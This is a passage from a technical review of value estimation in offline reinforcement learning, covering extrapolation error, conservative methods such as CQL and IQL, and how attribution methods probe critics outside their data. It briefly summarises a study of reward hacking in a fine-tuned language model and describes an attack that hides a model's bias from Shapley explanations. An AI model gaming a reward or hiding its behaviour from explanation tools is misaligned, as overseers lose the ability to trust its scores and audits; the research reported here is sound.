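With a fixed dataset, the same preference for (s3, up) produces no new transition, so the critic keeps using the value of 2 in its targets and nothing in the data can lower it. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2021) describes this as the key difference between the two settings. Overestimation leads an online agent to explore and then correct its estimates, while an offline agent's estimates can become steadily less accurate.

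Correction can stop before the critic is accurate, which matters for attribution. In the column, the estimate for (s3, up) stops at 0.86, although the true value is 0.81, because the agent no longer has a reason to move up. Its behaviour is now optimal, but credit calculated from the critic is still slightly wrong. An underestimate can last longer, since an agent avoids actions it underrates unless something else makes it explore.

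Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much of its own experience an agent needs. They repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari video games, in which an active agent played and a passive agent learned from the same batches in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 games, the passive critic strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation kept growing. In a further test on a few games, the passive agent did much better when 10–20% of its training data came from its own play, and it matched the active agent when half did.

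### Training only on observed returns

Errors at unseen actions cannot enter the training targets if the targets use no values for those actions. Regression on observed returns meets this condition, as does SARSA, whose targets use the value of the next recorded action. Gulcehre and colleagues train their critic with SARSA-style targets and maximize over actions only when the agent is deployed. Regression on returns and SARSA both estimate the value of the policy that gathered the data, which may be worse than the best policy the data could support.

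However, the value of (s3, up) in the column would still be 2. No target includes the pair, so training neither spreads the error nor corrects it. Anyone who uses this critic to choose the best action in s3 will choose the wrong one, and a counterfactual baseline that includes moving up will be too high.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup give an example in which the learned value of every recorded state-action pair is correct. There are two states and two actions, and the agent earns 1 for taking action a1 in state s0 and nothing otherwise. The data contains only the best behaviour, which is to take a1 in s0 to reach s1, then a0 in s1 to return to s0. With γ = 0.99, the correct values of these pairs are about 50.3 and 49.7, and a method that averages over similar recorded transitions learns both. But the data contains each action in only one state, so the method assigns a1 the value 50.3 in both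 states. In s1 it therefore ranks a1 above a0, the correct action.

Neural networks fail in the same way. Ostrovski and colleagues stopped training an Atari agent and used it only to generate data, while an exact copy of its network continued to train on that data. The copy learned by SARSA in one version and by regression on observed returns in another. Its error on the data became small, but its values for unusual actions were badly wrong and sometimes too high. When an agent chose actions by these values, its performance collapsed as severely as that of an agent trained by Q-learning, even though it had started from a good policy.

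They also tested the effect of bootstrapping by training the passive agent on targets from the active agent's critic. The passive critic no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but its agent still performed poorly in all but the easiest games. They conclude that the problem is caused by a network extrapolating from data that lacks the relevant actions, and that bootstrapping only amplifies it.

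### Critics that keep collecting data

A critic can make large errors before online correction takes effect. Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *For SALE*, observed this with an agent learning online in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They had added learned features to the critic's input, expanding the part that describes the action from 8 numbers to 256. Over ten runs, the reward rose overall but had large dips when the estimated values jumped. Using fewer action-dependent features could make the values more stable, and the size of the experience buffer also affected how severe the instability was. They suggest that with so many features, an unseen action looks much less like the recorded ones. Limiting the targets to the range of values seen in the data stabilised the critic.

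In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) measured the errors more directly, on a task where a simulated dog learns to walk. They held out 5% of the transitions during training to test the critic on unseen data from the buffer. They then reset the simulator to the held-out states, took the action the current policy would choose, and tested the critic on those transitions too. The error was larger on held-out data than on training data, and largest on the current policy's actions, whose values go into the targets. These errors occurred even though the critic used an architecture designed to prevent divergence and took the lower of two value estimates, a common defence against overestimation.

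They also varied the number of training updates per environment step between 1, 8 and 16. Overestimation grew with the number of updates, because the critic trained more on its own errors before new data arrived. New data prevented complete divergence, but the effects of severe early overestimation took a long time to fade. The one-state example also recovers slowly. If the agent starts taking the unseen action and trains only on those new transitions, each full update multiplies w by 0.99, so it takes about 385 updates to undo the growth from the first 100.

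Collecting new data also helps less if something other than the learned policy chooses the actions. Some agents act on plans made with a learned model of the environment, while their critic's targets use actions from a separate policy network. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *TD-M(PC)²* that this mismatch often causes persistent overestimation, even though the agent keeps collecting data.

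A critic can also underestimate the values of unseen actions. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a test of TD-MPC2, a planning agent of this kind, on a task in which a simulated dog learns to run. The researchers trained the agent without its planner, then used its critic to evaluate the actions of a much stronger policy. The critic greatly underestimated their values and predicted almost the same value for every episode, probably because it had never seen actions that led to high returns. Training with the planner, which tries many random actions, made the errors much smaller, but the critic still underestimated the values. An attribution based on the critic trained without the planner would hardly distinguish the stronger policy's best episodes from its worst.

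## How do training methods keep a critic away from unseen actions, and what does that do to its values?

An error at an unseen action spreads only if the action's value enters a training target. Offline methods prevent this by limiting which actions a target can use, by building targets only from recorded actions, or by lowering the values of unseen actions so that the policy avoids them. These methods were designed to make agents behave well. A critic trained with them can still have badly wrong values at unseen actions, and a counterfactual baseline depends on those values.

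### Limiting the actions in the target

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup change the Q-learning target so that the maximum covers only actions the dataset contains for the next state:

One training method keeps the critic away from unseen actions by restricting the maximum in the Q-learning update: Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s', a') ], where the maximum is taken only over actions a' with (s', a') in the data. Each learned value therefore estimates the return from taking a in s and then choosing the best actions found in the data, which may not be the best actions available.

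Here η is the learning rate. In the one-state example from the previous section, the target can now use only the recorded action, so it falls from 1.0395w to 0.99w. Each full update multiplies w by 0.99, so the error shrinks toward zero. After 100 updates, w is 37% of its initial value, whereas ordinary Q-learning made it 48 times its initial value. The value of the unseen action, 1.05w, shrinks too because both actions share the weight. In a table, which has no shared weights, the unseen action would keep its wrong value, as it does with SARSA.

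Fujimoto, Meger and Precup prove that in a deterministic environment, a policy's values have no extrapolation error, whatever the rewards, if and only if the policy stays within the recorded state-action pairs. If the data also includes an action from every non-terminal state it reaches, learning restricted to those pairs finds the best such policy, which does at least as well as the policy that gathered the data. When outcomes are random, removing the error completely may take infinitely many samples.

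With continuous actions, a dataset rarely contains the same state twice, so their deep version, BCQ, learns what a typical recorded action looks like. It computes a target in three steps:

1. A generative model trained on the data proposes n actions for the next state.
2. Another network shifts each proposal by at most Φ to raise its value.
3. Two critics evaluate the shifted actions, and the target uses the highest score, where an action's score is λ times the lower estimate plus 1 − λ times the higher one.

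If the two critics value an action at 10 and 6 and λ is 0.75, the action's score is 7. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the agent imitates the data. As n and Φ grow, the method approaches ordinary Q-learning.

BCQ's values stayed stable in the three Hopper experiments where DDPG's had been unstable or diverged. The BCQ agent matched or outperformed the agent that gathered the data in all three. It also did much better than a noisy demonstrator that acted at random 30% of the time.

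Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, argue that BCQ is too restrictive because it keeps the policy's probabilities close to those in the data. Suppose the data-gathering policy takes two actions, worth 0 and 10, equally often. A policy that copies it earns 5 on average, even though the data shows that the second action is better. Their method, BEAR, constrains only the policy's support. The policy may use any action that the data-gathering policy takes with probability at least ε, in any proportion, so it can choose the action worth 10 every time.

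BEAR trains the policy to maximise the lowest estimate among several critics within this constraint. Since the data-gathering policy is usually unknown, BEAR enforces the constraint approximately, by limiting a distance between actions sampled from the two policies. Kumar and colleagues also derive an error bound in which allowing more actions increases the error from poorly covered inputs, while allowing fewer increases the loss from excluding good policies. The threshold ε controls this trade-off, but the right setting depends on the task.

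### Training on recorded actions only

A generative model can propose an action that the data does not support, and the training target then again includes a guess. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids this risk by never evaluating an unseen action during training. Unlike SARSA, which estimates the value of the policy that gathered the data, IQL estimates the value of the best recorded actions.

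It trains a state-value network V alongside Q, using two losses averaged over the data:

L_V = |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², with u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

L_Q = (r + γV(s') − Q(s, a))²

The indicator 1(u < 0) is 1 when V is above Q and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions. A larger τ penalises V more for being too low than for being too high, which pulls it towards the value of the best recorded action; this is called expectile regression. If a state's recorded actions are worth 0 and 10 and occur equally often, V is 5 for τ = 0.5, 9 for τ = 0.9 and 9.9 for τ = 0.99.

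The separate V network keeps lucky outcomes from inflating the estimate. If V were fitted directly to individual targets, an action that once happened to lead to a good state would look good. Q averages over such outcomes first, and V then gives more weight to the better actions. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V never exceeds the highest optimal value among supported actions and, under certain assumptions, approaches it as τ approaches 1.

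In practice, V still depends on how often an action appears in the data. If the action worth 10 makes up 1% of the records, V is 0.83 for τ = 0.9 and 5 for τ = 0.99. A low V can therefore mean that the good action is rare in the data.

Kostrikov and colleagues compared IQL with methods that estimate the value of the policy that gathered the data, then improve that policy once. Those methods worked on simple locomotion tasks but did very poorly in mazes where the agent had to combine parts of different recorded routes. IQL did much better there because it carries the values of good actions back over many steps.

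IQL has the same problem as SARSA when used for attribution, because a counterfactual baseline still includes extrapolated values for unseen actions. Using V as the baseline instead means comparing each action with nearly the best recorded one, rather than with an average. In the example with equal frequencies and τ = 0.9, Q − V gives the actions credits of +1 and −9, while using their average value as the baseline gives +5 and −5.

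### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lets the critic evaluate unseen actions but trains it to rate them low. For each recorded state, it adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

α [ Σ μ(a|s) Q(s, a) − Σ π_D(a|s) Q(s, a) ] + ½ (Q(s, a) − target)²

Here π_D is the data-gathering policy, and μ is a distribution that favours actions to which the critic currently assigns high values. The penalty, scaled by α, lowers the values of actions drawn from μ and raises those of recorded actions. A common version replaces the first sum with log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smooth approximation of the maximum.

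In a table, setting the derivative of this loss to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α [ μ(a|s)/π_D(a|s) − 1 ].

Suppose two actions A and B end the episode and are both worth 5. The data contains A 90% of the time and B 10%, while μ and the current policy choose them equally often. With α = 1, the critic's value is 5.44 for A and 1 for B. The average under the policy is 3.22, which is 1.78 too low. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this shortfall as the Pearson χ² divergence between the current policy and the policy that gathered the data, which measures how much their probabilities differ and does not depend on rewards.

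If an action never occurs in the data, π_D is zero and the formula gives no finite result. The penalty pushes the value down and no observation pushes it back up. In a network, the final value depends on α, the shared weights and the length of training.

The penalty also has to be large enough. In the one-state example, if μ picks the unseen action while w is positive, a full update changes w to 1.0395w − 0.05α. With α = 1, w falls if it starts below about 1.27 and keeps growing if it starts above that. The restricted target stops the growth from any starting value.

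Kumar and colleagues prove that, for large enough α, the policy's average value under the critic is at most its true value. Individual values can still be too high, as A's is in the example. A simpler version without the second sum gives a lower bound for every action in the recorded states, but underestimates more. For simplicity, the proofs assume that the data contains every action in every recorded state, so they don't cover the unseen actions that cause the problem.

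CQL was most useful on datasets that mixed good and bad behaviour. On Hopper data from a random and an expert policy, its normalised score was 110.5, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 11.1. On data from a single policy, its advantage was usually small or absent.

### What pessimism guarantees

Another form of pessimism subtracts an explicit uncertainty penalty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes the pessimistic value as

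Q̃(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − Γ(s, a),

where Q̂ is the ordinary estimate and Γ is large where the data is thin. The policy chooses the action with the highest Q̃. In a table, Γ typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the pair occurs. For networks, ensemble disagreement is a common substitute.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) requires that, with high probability, Γ is at least as large as the estimation error of a single update at every state-action pair. A decision with one step shows why this helps. Let â be the action with the highest Q̃ and a* the truly best action. Then

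Q(s, â) ≥ Q̂(s, â) − Γ(s, â) ≥ Q̂(s, a*) − Γ(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a*) − 2Γ(s, a*).

The outer inequalities hold because Γ bounds the error, and the middle one holds because the policy chose â over a*. The agent therefore loses at most 2Γ(s, a*), however uncertain the other actions are. In longer tasks, the bound adds up the penalties along the path of the best policy. A dataset can omit thousands of bad actions without weakening the guarantee.

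The guarantee depends on how well the data covers the policy the agent is trying to match. In the tabular bound reviewed in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), the error from a state-action pair is proportional to how often the best policy visits it, divided by the square root of its share of the data. Cutting that share from 4% to 1% doubles the error from that pair. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that if the data never covers something the target policy needs, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

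The bound does not limit the error in values elsewhere. If the best action is worth 5 and is well covered by the data, the guarantee is the same whether an untried action is worth −100 or 4.9, and the critic may give it a value of 2 in either case. The theory also covers few of the critics engineers actually use. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that sharp and complete results exist only for relatively basic settings, and the book itself mostly treats finite tables.

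### A penalty can look like credit

A pessimistic critic's low value for an unseen action is partly a penalty for missing data, so credit calculated from the critic partly reflects that penalty too. This is an inference from the update rules, and none of the papers above tested it.

Suppose two actions are both truly worth 5, but only one occurs in the data. The critic correctly values the recorded action at 5 but values the unseen one at 2. If the policy chooses each half the time, the counterfactual baseline is 3.5, so the recorded action receives a credit of 1.5 and the unseen one −1.5, when both should receive 0. The unseen action's credit looks the same as that of an action that really is worse.

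Kumar and colleagues prove that, for large enough α, CQL's critic overstates the average difference in value between the data-gathering policy's actions and the actions CQL penalises. They call the method "gap-expanding" and consider this an advantage because it keeps the policy near the data. Anyone who uses the same critic to estimate how much an action contributed will overstate the contribution of recorded actions.

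The penalty also affects rare actions. Suppose the penalty Γ is 4/√n, where n is the number of records for an action, and two actions both have an estimate Q̂ of 5, one from 100 records and the other from 4. Their pessimistic values are 4.6 and 3, so a baseline that weights them equally is 3.8, which gives the common action a credit of 0.8 even though the estimates are the same. If the engineer has stored Γ separately, calculating the credit from Q̂ removes this error. With bootstrapping, however, Q̂ also contains penalties from later steps.

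CQL does not store its penalty separately, but an engineer could see the penalty's effect by training critics with different values of α and comparing the credit. In the earlier example with A and B, A's credit is 2.22 when α = 1 and 1.11 when α = 0.5, although its true credit is 0. Credit that changes this much with α comes largely from the penalty. Setting α to zero removes the penalty but lets the original extrapolation errors return.

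Newer methods apply pessimism more selectively. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a pessimistic estimate only to choose the action in the target, then insert that action's ordinary value without directly subtracting a penalty. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) describes a method that lowers the values of unseen actions classified as harmful and raises those of actions classified as beneficial. The resulting values depend on this classification, which cannot be checked directly against the data.

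Training a critic's gradient directly can also make gradient attributions carry information about the data. *SMAC* trains the critic's gradient with respect to the action to point towards actions that are common in successful recorded episodes. This may help training, but a large derivative could then mean that changing the action moves it towards denser data, even if the true return hardly changes.

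### Going beyond the data on purpose

Pessimism about unseen actions makes the most sense if the agent will never learn again. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links the dominance of pessimism to the assumption that the policy will be deployed exactly as it was trained. An agent that keeps learning can correct its overestimates, so avoiding unseen actions may do more harm than good.

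Some robotics researchers therefore let the policy go beyond the data. In *FlowDPG*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) do not explicitly constrain the policy to the support of the demonstrations, because they consider exploring beyond the demonstrations part of the purpose of reinforcement learning. But they train the critic with IQL, so its targets use only recorded actions, and part of the policy's loss keeps it close to successful behaviour. The rest of the loss moves the policy's actions along the critic's gradient, towards higher estimated values.

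One test of FlowDPG used a two-armed robot that places AirPods in their case. Over 25 trials, a policy trained only to imitate demonstrations succeeded 64% of the time. FlowDPG succeeded 88% of the time after offline training and 92% after further training on the robot. On a second robot, which cooks scrambled eggs, offline training alone raised the score from 64.2% to 85.8% of the available points.

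Shi and colleagues also examined how the policy's actions changed, using the same final critic to evaluate actions before and after training:

| | AirPods | Eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from nearby demonstrations | 9.93 → 10.02 | 7.35 → 7.48 |
| Predicted value of the policy's actions | 32.8 → 37.7 | 53.8 → 59.7 |
| Predicted value of demonstrated actions | 33.6 | 54.2 |

The actions moved only 1–2% further from the demonstrations, while their predicted values rose by 11–15%. Shi and colleagues point out that the higher values could reflect real improvement or errors in the critic that the policy has learned to exploit. They rely on the robot's success rate as independent evidence of improvement.

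They also checked whether the critic's gradient was informative. In runs of the imitation policy, actions that agreed more with the gradient tended to make more progress, with rank correlations of 0.36 for AirPods and 0.28 for eggs. This is evidence that the gradient is informative near the demonstrations, but they say it doesn't show that the gradient is reliable further away. When they removed a loss term that keeps the critic's inputs close to realistic actions, success with AirPods fell from 92% to 80%.

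These results are good evidence that a policy can improve without a strict support constraint, but weaker evidence that the critic's values can be trusted at actions far from the data, since the policy hardly moved away from the data. A robot's success also doesn't show that the critic valued the rejected actions correctly, and a counterfactual baseline includes those values.

### When a conservative agent resumes learning

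*SMAC* reports that agents trained with CQL, IQL or a related method often get worse as soon as they start learning online, even though their policies start close to the data. In two environments, this happened even when the offline dataset was large enough to learn an optimal policy, so a lack of data cannot fully explain it.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report a similar problem with language models. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher score from a learned reward model without doing the task better. They first trained Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimisation on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They tested values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379 for β, a setting that controls how closely this method keeps the model to its original behaviour.

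Each version was then trained on school mathematics problems, with three smaller models supplying the reward. The researchers separately measured how many answers were correct, which served as the true reward. They divided each measure by its starting value and tracked how far the learned reward rose above the true one. The positive gaps over training added up to 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

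This is weak evidence for a general rule. With only three settings, a perfect increasing order would occur by chance one time in six, and Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs. Their measure doesn't account for the gap being negative for most of training. They also used β to set the strength of a penalty during online training, so the versions differed in more than their offline training.

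There are also problems with Sahoo and colleagues' suggestion that conservative training makes answers less varied and so leaves the policy more exposed to errors in the reward model. The three policies were almost equally random before online training, and the most conservative one became slightly more random during it. Its answers were also closer to the reward model's training data, although the three reward models disagreed about them more. The experiment applied conservatism to the policy and used no pessimistic critic, so it doesn't show whether CQL or an uncertainty penalty would have the same effect.

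## Which attribution methods ask the critic about inputs outside its data?

Gradients, masking, interventional Shapley values and permutation importance can all depend on the critic's values at inputs outside its training data. This is easy to see with masking but harder to see with a gradient taken at a real input.

Few of these methods were designed for critics. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* traces SHAP and a related method, LIME, to work on explaining classifiers. Much of the evidence about how such methods fail comes from classifiers and regression models.

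### What each method feeds to the critic

Masking part of an image means overwriting its pixels with a baseline value, often black. The critic then receives a game frame with a black patch, and the masked region's attribution is the drop in predicted value. Blurring instead replaces the region with a smoothed copy of itself, which is less abrupt but still produces a frame the game would not draw. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels as a dog. An attribution for a photograph of a dog would then partly measure the classifier's reaction to black pixels.

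Interventional Shapley values replace absent features with values from randomly chosen recorded inputs. Each replacement value is realistic by itself, but its combination with the kept features may not be. Suppose the input to explain is a car doing 100 km/h on a motorway and the random draw is a car parked in a garage. If the method keeps the speed and replaces the location, the critic evaluates a car doing 100 km/h in a garage. Conditional sampling would avoid this combination by choosing only locations that fit the speed.

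A plain gradient needs only the original input. Integrated gradients average the derivative along a straight path from a baseline x' to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x' + t(x − x')) dt

Here f is the critic and t runs from 0 at the baseline x' to 1 at the input x. If the baseline is a black image and the program uses 50 steps, the critic receives the original frame at 2% brightness, then 4%, and so on up to full brightness. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x').

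Action substitution, as in COMA, gives the critic an unseen input whenever the data lacks the substituted combination.

### Two features that always agree

A critic with two features is enough to show the effect on the numbers. Suppose the features always agree, so only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) occur, equally often, with returns of 0 and 1. Every critic of the form

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂)

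fits this data perfectly, because x₁ − x₂ is zero at both inputs. Training fixes f at 0 and 1 and leaves c free. But c determines the values at the two inputs that never occur, since f(1,0) = 1 + c and f(0,1) = −c.

To explain the output at (1,1), interventional sampling fills in each absent feature with 0 or 1, each half the time. The characteristic function is then

- v(∅) = ½ f(0,0) + ½ f(1,1) = 0.5
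- v({1}) = ½ f(1,0) + ½ f(1,1) = 1 + c/2
- v({2}) = ½ f(0,1) + ½ f(1,1) = 0.5 − c/2
- v({1,2}) = f(1,1) = 1

With two features, each joins first in one ordering and second in the other, so the Shapley values are

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})] = ½ (0.5 + c/2) + ½ (0.5 + c/2) = 0.5 + c/2

φ₂ = ½ [v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({1})] = ½ (−c/2) + ½ (−c/2) = −c/2

They add up to 0.5 for every c, as they should, so checking the total doesn't reveal the problem.

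The gradient at (1,1) is (1 + c, −c). Its first component compares f(1,1) with the value at a nearby input where only x₁ has changed:

[f(1 + h, 1) − f(1, 1)] / h = [1 + h + ch − 1] / h = 1 + c

The input (1 + h, 1) is outside the support for every nonzero h, however small, so even a gradient at a training point depends on the critic's values outside the support.

Integrated gradients from the baseline (0,0) give the same attributions, because this critic's gradient is the same everywhere. Their path runs along the diagonal, through points such as (0.5, 0.5). Even if the data covered the whole diagonal, it would not determine c, because x₁ − x₂ is zero there. Masking one feature at a time with 0 also gives f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1 + c for x₁ and f(1,1) − f(1,0) = −c for x₂.

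| Attribution of (x₁, x₂) at (1,1) | c = 0 | c = −1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, integrated gradients or masking with 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (4, −3) |
| Interventional Shapley values | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (2, −1.5) |

The three critics make identical predictions on all the data. According to the attributions, the first uses only x₁, the second uses only x₂, and the third uses both in opposite directions. The attributions describe the three formulas accurately, but they are not evidence about which feature produces the return, because the data contains no such evidence.

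In a training run, c can depend on the initial weights, because the data do not determine it. Take a linear critic w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ trained by gradient descent. Training on (0,0) never changes the weights, and training on (1,1) always changes both by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its initial value. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3, which corresponds to c = −0.3. A different random start gives a different attribution. If both weights start at zero, they end at 0.5 each, and the features share the credit equally because of the initialisation rather than anything the critic learned from the data.

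Gradient-based saliency avoids the large errors of distant inputs by using the model's behaviour close to the data. But a derivative divides a small change in output by an equally small change in input, so staying close to the data doesn't make it any more accurate. This qualifies the claim by Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, that gradient-based saliency does not suffer from extrapolation because it stays close to the data.

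Features in real tasks seldom agree perfectly, and a single record of (1,0) would give an estimate of c, but that estimate can be poor. If one record in a thousand is (1,0), a dataset of 10,000 contains about ten. If returns have a standard deviation of 5, the average of those ten is uncertain by about 5/√10 = 1.6, and so is c. That is enough to change the sign of x₂'s attribution if c is near zero.

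### When an explanation carries no information

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of example into a general test of explanations. Suppose somebody knows that a model belongs to some class of functions and knows its prediction at one input x₀. The candidates are the functions in the class that give the same prediction at x₀. An explanation rules out the candidates that would have produced a different explanation. The paper calls an explanation informative if the remaining set is strictly less complex than the full set of candidates. Complexity here measures how well the best function in a set can match random labels of +1 and −1 at n points drawn from the data distribution.

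Their result for data on a low-dimensional surface uses the unit square, with all data spread evenly along the diagonal x₁ = x₂. They divide the square into a k-by-k grid. The candidates are all functions that are constant within each cell, take values between −1 and 1 and average zero over the data. The interventional SHAP explanation is not informative for any such function, any input x₀ or any n.

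The proof uses the cells that don't touch the diagonal. Changing a function there alters its SHAP values but not its predictions on the data. So for any candidate that matches the prediction at x₀, we can construct another that behaves identically on the data and has the required explanation. Knowing the explanation therefore doesn't narrow down how the model behaves on real inputs. The average has to be zero because SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average, so we could otherwise work out the average from them.

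When the data covers the whole square, the same kind of explanation on the same grid is informative if n is large enough. The lack of support makes the difference here, but full support is not always enough. Günther and colleagues prove that for decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP is uninformative even if the data has a density over the whole space. SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the model's average and its values at inputs that share at least one coordinate with x₀, and a deep enough tree can set those values independently of its values at any finite sample. SHAP becomes informative again if the depth is limited.

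Similarly, gradients are uninformative over all differentiable functions, even if the gradient's size is limited. They become informative if the gradient's rate of change is also limited, because the slope at one input then restricts the function's values nearby. Günther and colleagues say that integrated gradients might behave differently, because the path they integrate along crosses a larger region.

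Günther and colleagues argue that even if an explanation is meant to account for only one prediction, and nobody needs to reconstruct the model from it, it should reveal something about the model's behaviour elsewhere, because these algorithms compute it from that behaviour. A more practical limitation is that "informative" is a yes-or-no property, so the theory doesn't measure how much an explanation would reveal about a trained critic, which belongs to a much narrower class than all grid functions or all deep trees.

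An attacker can also mislead an attribution method by changing a model's outputs on inputs outside its data. Yeh and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which a model stays biased on real inputs but behaves differently on the artificial ones that an explanation method uses. Its Shapley values then make it appear unbiased, and a test on ordinary data may not detect the change.

### Importance scores from shuffled data

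Permutation importance measures how much a trained model relies on a feature across a dataset by shuffling the feature's values among the records and computing the increase in the model's loss. In the two-feature example, shuffling x₂ creates (1,0) or (0,1) half the time, and the prediction is wrong by c or −c for those inputs. With squared error, the importance of x₂ is c²/2, and that of x₁ is (1 + c)²/2. For c = 3 these are 4.5 and 8, although the variance of the returns is only 0.25.

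Hooker and Mentch explained this effect with simulations in which they knew each feature's true weight. They generated ten features between 0 and 1 and an outcome equal to a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1 and the ninth a weight of 1.2. All features were independent in one version, and x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 in the other. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 records and averaged the feature rankings over 50 simulations.

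All the models ranked the features correctly when the features were independent. When x₁ and x₂ were correlated, the forests and networks ranked them above the three other features of equal weight, and often above x₉. The linear models still ranked the features correctly because the true function was linear, so they extrapolated correctly to the shuffled inputs.

A smaller simulation shows what happened at those inputs. The outcome depended only on x₁, and x₂ was again strongly correlated with x₁. Within the data, the forest's predictions depended almost entirely on x₁. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, they depended on both, because each tree predicted the average of whichever training data its splits grouped with that corner. Shuffling x₂ moved many records into those corners, so x₂ appeared to matter even though it had no effect on the outcome. Neural networks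 failed in a different way, as predictions varied much more across 100 networks trained in this setting when the inputs were away from the data than when they were within it.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found much larger distortions in real data. They used the Boston Housing dataset, which has 506 records with 13 features each. Its house values have a mean of about 22.5 and a variance of about 84. A linear regression with pairwise interactions fitted the data best, with an R² of about 0.92 on test data. They compared ordinary shuffling with a restricted version that changes only the part of a feature that the other features don't predict.

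| Feature in the linear regression | Ordinary shuffling | Restricted shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| ZN (land zoned for large plots) | about 220 | about 0.72 |
| CRIM (crime rate) | about 95 | about 0.65 |

ZN was the most important feature under ordinary shuffling, but the property tax rate and access to highways ranked highest under restricted shuffling. Another restricted method, which uses artificial copies of the features (knockoffs), lowered ZN's importance only to 54, so the size of the correction depends heavily on the method.

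SHAP values for the same regression were also implausible. For a house worth 8.8, with a predicted value of 6.0, the tax rate had a SHAP value of 448. Borgonovo and colleagues examined the predictions used to compute it and found one of −1,000, which would mean paying the buyer to take the house.

Extrapolation explains only part of the fall from 220 to 0.72. Restricted shuffling measures only what a feature adds beyond the others, so it gives correlated features less importance even when the model is exact. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation with a correlation of 0.9, x₁ has an importance of about 0.17 under the true function with ordinary shuffling and 0.03 with restricted shuffling. The prediction of −1,000 is clearer evidence of extrapolation because it shows the model failing at a specific artificial input.

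The damage also depends on the type of model. Borgonovo and colleagues report that the overall impact was low for a neural network and a random forest trained on the same data. The network's most important features were largely the same under each method, but ordinary shuffling made highway access about 300% more important than restricted shuffling did.

### A critic that valued the wall

Features that always agree also occur in reinforcement learning. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and avoids obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In their training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, so the coin and the wall predicted the reward equally well, like x₁ and x₂.

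To find out whether the critic used the coin or the end wall, one test compared its average values on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. An end wall without a coin never occurs in the training levels, so the test deliberately uses unseen inputs, which is appropriate for studying how the critic generalises. The result does not measure what the coin is worth, and in fact all the reward comes from the coin.

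Langosco and colleagues also mapped the gradient of the critic's value with respect to each pixel. The maps highlighted the end wall and occasionally the coin, enemies and buzzsaws, with the wall at least as prominent as the coin. The gradients' signs were hard to interpret, since a buzzsaw, which kills the player, sometimes appeared to raise the value, so they used only their sizes. They say the maps alone show that the wall matters more than the coin, but don't rule out that the coin matters somewhat. Comparing images with and without the coin gave a clearer answer.

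The critic's values also failed to explain what the agent did. In a version of the game where the agent could pass through the end wall, the critic's value estimate peaked just to the left of the wall. The agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it reached it. If the policy had followed the critic, the agent would have stopped at the peak or come back to it. The policy and the critic generalised differently even though they share the convolutional network that processes the image. An attribution of this critic would correctly show that the wall matters to its value estimate, but would give the wrong reason for the agent's movement.

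More varied data can separate the features. When as few as 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was much less likely to ignore the coin. Langosco and colleagues measured this in the agent's behaviour, so the result doesn't show how much the critic's values improved.

### Removing chess pieces

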